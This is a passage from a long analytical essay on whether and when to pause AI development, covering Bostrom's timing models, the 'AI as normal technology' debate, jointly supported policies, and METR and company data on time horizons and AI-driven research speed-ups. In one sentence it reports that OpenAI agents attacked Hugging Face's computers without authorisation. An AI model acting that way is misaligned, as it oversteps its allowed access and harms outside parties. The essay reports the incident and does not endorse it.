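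He also considers what happens if researchers can test the system during the pause. They should then launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. In one example, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. In another, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rises slightly. The tests he imagines are crude and usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They help only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

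### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom says that his models don't by themselves support any policy, partly because real governments may carry out a pause badly. An early pause could look pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Development could move to less careful countries. If the rules exempted national security, it could move into the armed forces, where fewer outsiders could see it. Enforcement could require a control apparatus, which could outlast its purpose. A pause would also prolong the time people face the dangers of existing AI without anything better to help them.

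Bostrom worries least about a leading company that uses part of its lead to take precautions, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. A worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, since nobody would be free to continue elsewhere. He suggests that this could happen by accident if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

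Judging by Lifland's figures, an agreement is much more likely to collapse than to become permanent by accident, at least while companies and governments still want better AI.

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called most of Bostrom's list strawmen. The commenter accepted that people might have regarded a pause in 2023 as pointless, but thought they were unlikely to see a pause in 2026 that way. This answers the worry about pausing too early, but not the worry that development would move elsewhere, which depends on who joins the pause.

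### People who don't exist yet

Many critics object to leaving out future generations. If a launch goes wrong, people now alive lose the rest of their lives, and the people who might have lived after them are never born. The next table continues the example in which the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Launch after | Risk of catastrophe at launch | Chance that someone alive today survives to a successful launch |
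|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 50% |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 64% |
| 19.6 years | 6% | 57% |
| 30 years | 2% | 46% |

A 30-year delay is slightly worse for people now alive than launching immediately at even odds, but far better for humanity as a whole.

One of Bostrom's readers suggested a case in which people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In this example, the best delay would increase from 9.4 to 19.6 years and the risk would fall by two-thirds. Even modest concern for future people can therefore make a large difference, but it helps much less if research is slow. If the risk fell by only 1 per cent a year, the same sacrifice would allow about seven years of delay and reduce the risk from 50 to 46 per cent.

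Giving future generations full weight still doesn't lead to a permanent ban. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considered humanity as a whole, for which the danger of waiting is that some other disaster might destroy civilisation first. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent from AI could be a rational gamble. If the chance of such a disaster is 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay in the example is about 38 years; at 0.5 per cent, it is about 23 years. These delays are close to the decades that MIRI has in mind.

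Bostrom replied to his critics that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, only that it deserves some weight. He also argued that governments come closer to this view than to equal concern for everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on present citizens than on the distant future. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out. That seems right, and few voters would be indifferent to whether humanity survives.

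In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom also argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about this. He expects that most people would think it mad to accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. Bostrom's answer to a similar objection was that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but may still want someone to work out the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open how eight billion people would decide. A worldwide vote would also add considerably to the time needed to set up a launch.

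### Stopping at the last moment

Bostrom's short pause comes when a company already has a system that could become superintelligent. Most of his models assume that the world is no more dangerous during the pause than before it. In one variation he doubles the death rate during the pause, to allow for new weapons or a major war, and the best pause usually becomes shorter. If Barnett is right, governments would also have lost their easiest means of control by then. One of Bostrom's readers compared the plan to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. When Gan's model included the danger from AI that already exists, waiting for a late pause had little or no benefit.

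Competition also makes pausing difficult. The 1.3-year pause that often appears in Bostrom's results is about two to four times as long as the American lead over China. He concedes that the leading company may be only a few months ahead of its competitors, so it could not complete such a pause alone.

Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were level in AI, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. The treaty would be small, but governments would have to prepare it while companies were still developing AI quickly. His advice therefore gives governments a reason to make many of the preparations that Barnett wants, and perhaps less time to make them.

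His side can reply that an early pause must also be enforced, and for much longer. If a government can't hold companies back for one year when the danger is obvious, it may not be able to do so for thirty years when it isn't. This is a good argument against relying on a permanent ban, but a weaker one against an early pause of a few years, which would stop AI development before it became dangerous while governments improved their ability to halt it.

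### How much depends on the benefits

Some readers dismissed the figure of 1,400 years as arbitrary. In the example with a 50 per cent risk falling by a tenth each year, replacing 1,400 years with a million shortens the best delay only from 9.4 to 9.1 years. But if life expectancy after superintelligence were only 60 years and life were no better in other ways, the best delay would be 19.5 years.

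The distribution of the benefits matters too. The simplest test counts average years of life, so killing 97 per cent of people would count as an improvement if the other 3 per cent then lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Other readers pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death. For example, a few people who controlled superintelligence might dominate everyone else forever. The models leave this out, and including it would favour a longer delay if the extra time made such an outcome less likely.

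Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. A reader complained that Bostrom treats medical progress as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, but said progress had been slow so far. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and saw this as another reason for any pause to come late.

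Aguirre would draw a different conclusion, since he thinks AI within his limits could provide most of what people want. If such AI doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, the best delay in the example would rise from 9.4 to about 15 years. A permanent ban would still be the wrong choice unless safety research stopped making progress.

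## The view that AI will change society slowly

Bostrom's calculations assume that a successful superintelligence would start lengthening lives soon after launch. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, doubt that any AI will change the world so suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive. They call AI "normal" because they expect people to adopt it gradually and think people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, safety rules and liability for accidents. They don't use the word to mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they added that it doesn't mean "mundane or predictable" either.

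If AI changes society as slowly as "AI as Normal Technology" predicts, governments have decades to deal with most of the dangers, and a halt would sacrifice a great deal and achieve little. The paper leaves out military AI, which is a large gap in a debate about treaties between rival powers.

### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" to mean developing better methods and models, "application" to mean building products from them, and "adoption" to mean people and organisations using those products and changing how they work. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan gives language models as an example of invention and an AI code editor as an example of application. Adoption begins when individuals use such an editor to make simple apps.

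Invention can move quickly, especially when a computer can do the testing. AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, took only a few hours to learn to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, as better software allowed more driving, which in turn improved the software. But that loop took over two decades because developers had to limit how far each version could drive until they knew it was safe.

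Adoption is often slower still, because organisations have to change. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained much from it only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines, and they also had to change how they hired and trained workers.

People have good reasons to adopt AI slowly where mistakes can hurt someone. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The test data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that comes too late to be useful in practice.

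Suppose a hospital will get a good diagnostic system after one year of invention, two years of product development and seven years of trials, approvals and retraining. If AI companies invent ten times as fast, the total falls only from ten years to a little over nine. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds however fast AI methods improve. It wouldn't hold for a use of AI that could skip the trials, approvals and retraining.

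### What governments could do with decades

Suppose a government needs three years to notice a harm, pass a rule and find out whether the rule works. If AI changes society over thirty years, the government can go through this process ten times, so a mistake in the first rule matters little. A takeoff that lasts one year would be over before the government had finished the process once.

Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of this kind of learning. Automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices, and regulators then introduced circuit breakers that interrupt trading. Cruise, a self-driving car company, took more risks than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. Learning from social media has gone less well. Investigators can usually trace a car crash to its cause, but researchers still disagree about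 what recommendation algorithms have done to people, and regulators have been slow to act. Some uses of AI will probably be like social media in this way, and a government might learn much less from thirty years of experience with them.

Their main recommendation is resilience, or preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Mail filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people whether or not AI wrote the email. Similarly, firms that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used AI.

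In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan compare the present with the early years of the internet, when malicious programs spread from computer to computer and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Developers got better at fixing flaws, companies paid outsiders to report them, and defenders used automated tools to find them first. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the process was painful, and that more government help might have reduced the damage.

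Kapoor and Narayanan's theory that organisations adopt AI slowly creates a difficulty for defence, because they concede that defenders often have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, while attackers don't. If hospitals take seven years to adopt a useful diagnostic system, they may be slow to adopt better security too, and attackers could take advantage of the delay. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and they want governments to invest in protecting them. But they also think the US government is bad at this sort of work, which requires new laws, money and cooperation between agencies. So resilience would take time to build too, and they don't estimate how long.

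### Why restricting access could add danger

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most forms of nonproliferation, their term for policies that keep powerful AI in few hands. Examples are licences for developers and bans on open models, which anyone can download. They think such policies could make AI more dangerous.

Defenders would lose useful tools. Google, for example, uses language models to find flaws in open-source software. Hospitals and small companies would obey the rules, while criminals and hostile states could ignore them and train their own models. With AI concentrated in fewer companies, most products might rely on the same two or three models, and one flaw could affect them all, much as malicious programs spread among computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the licensed companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research requires. A government that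 relied on keeping AI scarce might also neglect its other defences, and a leak or a cheaper training method would then leave everyone exposed.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best ones. For a longer delay, a government would have to control what people may download and publish. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

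They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of government. Most proposals for a halt do the first two. A president who stopped AI companies by emergency order would do all three.

These arguments are stronger against rules about who may have AI than against a worldwide halt. Under MIRI's draft treaty, everyone, including defenders, could keep using existing models. The fact that open models are only months behind would matter much less, because the leading developers would have stopped too. The treaty would still become harder to enforce as training got cheaper, so MIRI's team would also restrict research. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude instead that enforcement would become increasingly draconian, which is a reason not to begin a halt. Their worry about concentrated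 control also applies to the treaty, which the United States and China would run.

An expert's estimate that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction wouldn't change the minds of people who hold this view. They think such estimates have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to using the 10 per cent figure to justify a halt, but if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can show that it is small.

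### How fast people are adopting AI

In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most of them used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt the common claim that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted personal computers.

More recent evidence comes from the US Census Bureau's survey of firms. Asked the same question each time, about 18 per cent said they were using AI in November 2025 and about 22 per cent in July 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of firms will use AI by early 2031. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, half will by spring 2029. Neither date is decades away, but Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades is for the changes AI will bring, and a firm can use AI without having changed much because of it.

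Research on programming comes closer to testing that. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Something other than writing code must have been holding back most new software, although some of the extra work may not have reached users yet.

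Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told NPR that AI would keep improving fast but would spread through the economy more slowly and messily than the industry assumes, according to Search Engine Journal's *MIT, Anthropic & OpenAI Sent The Same Warning*.

All this evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the wider economy, but we can learn much less from it about what AI companies can do with their own models.

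### Research inside a few companies

A company that uses AI to improve AI can give a new model to its own researchers on the day training finishes, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it or going through seven years of trials and approvals. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI is increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) predicts that automation will increase each leading laboratory's effective workforce from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

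The AI Futures Project makes this its main objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become so capable that any argument about what AI can't do would be irrelevant. Slow adoption elsewhere would not protect against that. It could even mislead a government that watched employment and productivity figures for signs of danger, because the economy might look ordinary until the loop was well under way.

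Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI has helped build AI for years, and they expect its share of the work to grow gradually. They also argue that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the laboratory. In their view, an AI that can do everything people can would have to learn from the real world, where some lessons take a long time. But they concede that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with their best-known opponents, repeats the concession.

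The reply is convincing for medicine, where nobody can find out in a week how a drug affects patients over five years. It is weaker for AI research, because much of that work takes place on computers. Feedback there can come quickly, more as it did for AlphaZero than as it does for self-driving cars, although large experiments can still take months. One reader of the joint statement also questioned whether real-world feedback is scarce, since many sensors and AI products already supply it.

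Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a capable AI isn't necessarily a powerful one, because organisations test a system on small tasks before they trust it with important decisions. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, the owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 even though nobody had trusted them with its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that they have been recommending better security. Still, the attack shows that an AI can do damage outside its company before anyone has adopted it.

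In a conference talk that same month, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework was correct unless something like recursive self-improvement caused a sudden break. Even then, he argued, nothing a company achieved in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. That is a good answer to fears about jobs, but most supporters of a halt worry more about losing control of AI.

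By November he and Kapoor were treating self-improvement as something to investigate. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They want evidence on the prospects of self-improvement as well as the pace of adoption.

### Measures that both camps support

Their opponents in the joint statement were Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. The three had written AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at almost everything within a few years. At a workshop in July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and others spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Both camps thought AI would probably not match top humans at virtually everything before 2029. They also thought AI might soon beat experts on most existing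 tests, so high scores alone can't settle their argument.

The two camps support several of the same policies, for partly different reasons.

| Measure | How it helps if change takes decades | How it helps if AI research speeds up soon |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose their models' abilities, safety measures and incidents | Regulators can learn from early harms | Governments may notice the acceleration in time to respond |
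| Independent auditors test models during and after training | Auditors can find faults before customers do | Auditors can find dangerous abilities before a company uses them internally |
| The law protects whistleblowers and outside safety researchers | Staff can expose ordinary negligence | Staff can expose a secret project |
| Governments hire technical experts | Officials write better rules for each industry | Officials can judge a crisis without relying on the companies |
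| Nobody gives AI control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres | Unreliable software causes fewer disasters | AI with harmful goals has less power |

Any of these measures can start before people agree on a date. They will still have been useful if change is slow, and will have required far smaller sacrifices than a halt. If change is fast, most of them could be in place sooner than a treaty. The first two would also provide evidence about which camp is right. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that governments should watch for a secret burst of self-improvement, although they don't expect one to produce superintelligence.

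The camps agree less about measures that centralise or spread control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing open models because this spreads power and helps defenders, but they admit that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change policy if the direction of AI development changes. The joint list includes some of Barnett's preparations for a halt, such as company reporting and whistleblower protection. It omits his proposal to move small users into large data centres, which would create the kind of concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid.

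Agreement between the camps hasn't been enough to get the measures adopted. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety research.

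## What measurements say about the speed of AI progress

Some of the evidence that could settle the argument between the two camps already exists. It concerns how soon powerful AI will arrive, whether AI is speeding up its own development, how quickly a compute threshold loses its effect, and how long a trailing country would need to catch up. Much of it comes from AI companies, while the most widely used independent figures come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests leading models.

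### How long a task AI can do

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and times how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at tasks of each length. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which that chance is one-half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that length is measured in human working time, so it describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. On tasks they can do, agents are usually several times faster than a person.

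The 80 per cent horizon is the same measure with a stricter standard. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, the 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The gap is large because the curve is shallow. It has the form

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b × log₂(h / t)

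where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that b is about 0.4. The model would then have a 63 per cent chance at a two-hour task and a 43 per cent chance at an eight-hour one. METR finds that both horizons have grown at about the same rate, so the stricter standard delays any given milestone without changing the trend.

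In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Most later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. The January figures came from a new set of 228 tasks. On the old set of 170, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days, so the choice of tasks alone can shorten the estimate by about a fifth. The new set also lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent.

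The most capable models are the hardest to measure. Only 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from following sparse data too closely, and this lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. In May it added a warning that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. It had just measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so it has no precise figure for that model's horizon.

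Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) illustrates the uncertainty. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she decided her guess was much too low.

METR's time horizon trend seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times never changed by more than 10 per cent. This is expected, because an error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing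 its slope. The trend could still be wrong if METR hired better people for the harder tasks, and nobody outside METR has the data to check whether it did.

A subtler problem is that difficulty doesn't rise steadily with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration but can't explain all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that stretch in February 2025, with a horizon of an hour, and nine months later Opus 4.5 reached more than five hours on the new tasks, a doubling time of less than four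 months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combination of many tests into one scale, has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At that rate the horizon doubles every 4.0 to 4.3 months, in line with METR's figures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule comes from the same models and both measures rely mostly on work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. An essay on the EA Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, adds that nobody has a scale on which each point stands for the same amount of ability. A steady 15 points a year could therefore hide either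 a slowdown or an acceleration.

### How AI does on real research

METR's tasks have clear instructions and an answer that can be checked. Most research has neither. Two companies have begun to publish figures on how their agents do on this kind of research.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Because October's 35 per cent exceeds March's 23 per cent on tasks half as long, the task length agents could manage at a 23 per cent success rate more than doubled in seven months. Success rates also varied widely with the kind of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

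In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data to argue that the benchmarks are misleading. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates of these task lengths based on the Epoch index and METR's tasks would be 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

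Part of that gap comes from how people measure time. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Even after a full tenfold correction, benchmarks are still too optimistic by a factor of three or four. If time horizons double every four months, AI would close the remaining gap in about eight months.

Naam's other claim is more damaging to short timelines. He says that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart imply, which would mean the gap is widening. That may be right, but the period is only four months long, and researchers probably hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

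METR has also tried to test less tidy work. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also says the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of the update. Models kept improving exponentially on some kinds of work. But when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies improve their models largely by rewarding right answers, which is difficult for problems like choosing a promising line of research, where nobody can quickly say what the right answer is.

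### From sixteen hours to a working year

A task of 2,000 hours would take a person about a year. The horizon has to double seven times to get there from 16 hours. The table shows how many months it would take to reach 2,000 hours from three starting points, at three doubling times.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
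| 16 hours, 50% success on METR's tasks | 7 | 20 | 28 | 49 |
| 4 hours, 80% success on METR's tasks | 9 | 26 | 36 | 63 |
| 16 minutes, 80% success on OpenAI's research | 13 | 38 | 52 | 90 |

The first two rows start from Mythos Preview in spring 2026, so the first row ends in late 2027, the summer of 2028 or the spring of 2030. The last row starts from October 2026. A treaty that takes two to three years to set up would be late or only just in time in the fastest case, and ready with more than four years to spare in the slowest.

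These dates are not forecasts. The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, and an error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction would move the dates by three and a half to eight months. METR has no year-long tasks, so it can't tell whether the trend will hold that far. The doubling time could shorten if AI speeds up research, or lengthen if models remain weak at judgement. A 2,000-hour horizon would not by itself make an AI the Automated Coder, because a company whose AI fails half of its year-long projects and needs clear instructions for the others could still depend on human engineers.

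### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure, which measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If a quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about a third faster.

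Anthropic said in June that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the best internal model in October estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Even accurate estimates from staff wouldn't show how much faster the whole company was progressing. If half of all research work went twelve times faster and the other half didn't change, progress would be less than twice as fast.

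In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), however, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

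METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company. Its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), supersedes the August statement. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

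The result depends partly on unreleased models and on the comparison used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that public models alone could show a single jump in 2026 and otherwise steady progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Naam suggests that Anthropic may have sped up partly by catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

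Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and show others how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves governments relying on METR's judgement about the number that matters most to the length of takeoff.

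The exact figure matters to Anthropic because, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already reached that point, while Anthropic told investors only that it might do so imminently. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of an increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone brings the pace to about 1.7, so a company could still argue that it is below the threshold of 2.

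A doubled pace doesn't show that progress has begun to feed itself. That depends on Davidson's question of how quickly new ideas get harder to find. METR's figure of 1.9 only compares the slope of a line before October 2025 with the slope after it. A one-off gain from better tools would make the line steeper but still straight, whereas a feedback loop would make it curve upwards, and a year of data is too little to tell the two apart. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could follow within a year applies if the acceleration compounds, and nobody has measured whether it will.

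The evidence is tentative and mixed. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and staff told it that people still lead most of the research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a separate experiment in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. The best model gained about 1.5 per cent more, and two older ones made no real progress. METR estimated that a 1 per cent gain costs about $2,500 when people do the work, so the best models were roughly competitive with human volunteers on small budgets and worse on larger ones. Anthropic's unreleased models may do better.

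The measurements offer support both to people who expected a fast takeoff and to those who didn't. Mowshowitz says a doubled pace is several months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027, while Naam says the scenario's task lengths are more than a hundred times too long for real work. Both could be right if models help their makers a great deal with short research tasks long before they can manage a project.

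### How fast a compute threshold weakens

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A threshold with a thousandfold margin would last about six years at the lowest rate and less than two at the highest. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things.

The estimate of about three comes from comparing how much compute models from 2012 to 2023 needed to predict text equally well. It leaves out improvements companies make to a model afterwards, such as training it to reason through a problem, and these can matter a lot. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses an OpenAI chart in which GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 at predicting text, although it came almost three years later and was far more capable. So threefold is probably too low for a treaty concerned with what models can do.

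MIRI's range of 16 to 60 measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Developers who are catching up can train on the leader's outputs and copy its proven methods, which isn't possible for an ability that no model has yet. The high figures therefore apply to rebuilding an existing banned model, and are probably too high for building the first dangerous one. Epoch AI's estimate lies between the two and covers improvements in training data as well as in algorithms.

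METR's report on Anthropic suggests that all of these figures may be out of date. Suppose growth in compute supplied half of the company's earlier progress and still supplies the same amount. For the total pace to double, methods must now improve three times as fast as before. A threefold yearly gain from better methods would become a 27-fold gain (3 × 3 × 3), and a threshold that would have lasted six years would last about two. Nobody has published the real split between compute and methods, and one company's secrets take time to reach others. But a government that sets a threshold using data from before 2024 is probably overestimating how long it will last.

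### How far behind the followers are

The average lag of seven months that Epoch AI reports for Chinese models, and the six to eight months often quoted for open models, both measure the time between a leading model first reaching a certain score and a follower reaching it. These past lags are a poor guide to how long the follower would need if the leader stopped, since much of the follower's speed comes from copying.

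The lag also becomes misleading if the leader accelerates. Suppose both countries gain 15 points a year on the Epoch index and the follower is seven months, or about 9 points, behind. The leader then doubles its pace for a year while the follower continues as before. The gap grows to about 24 points, but the measured lag rises only to nine and a half months, because that is how long ago the leader passed the follower's new level. At its own pace, the follower would need 19 months to reach the leader's current level.

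Tests of public models also miss part of the lead. METR saw three unreleased Anthropic models that were better than anything the public could use, and outsiders know even less about what Chinese companies have not released. But test scores can overstate how good a follower's models are if it trained them to do well on tests. The usual estimate of a seven-month lead could therefore be too low or too high, and this uncertainty matters most for a surgical pause.

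### What forecasters expect

Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the Automated Coder. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, who are people with good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later median dates for artificial general intelligence, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

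The two groups are forecasting different events. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than automating software engineering. Its dates also apply only if such AI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance. For an expert with those views, the date by which such AI has an even chance of having arrived would be later than 2050.

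But the definitions explain only a small part of the difference. The AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff ends with AI at least as capable as the institute's definition requires. Adding 18 months to the project's dates gives mid-2028 to mid-2032 at the latest, so about fifteen years of disagreement remain. Most of that disagreement must be about how long takeoff lasts, the quantity with the weakest measurements.

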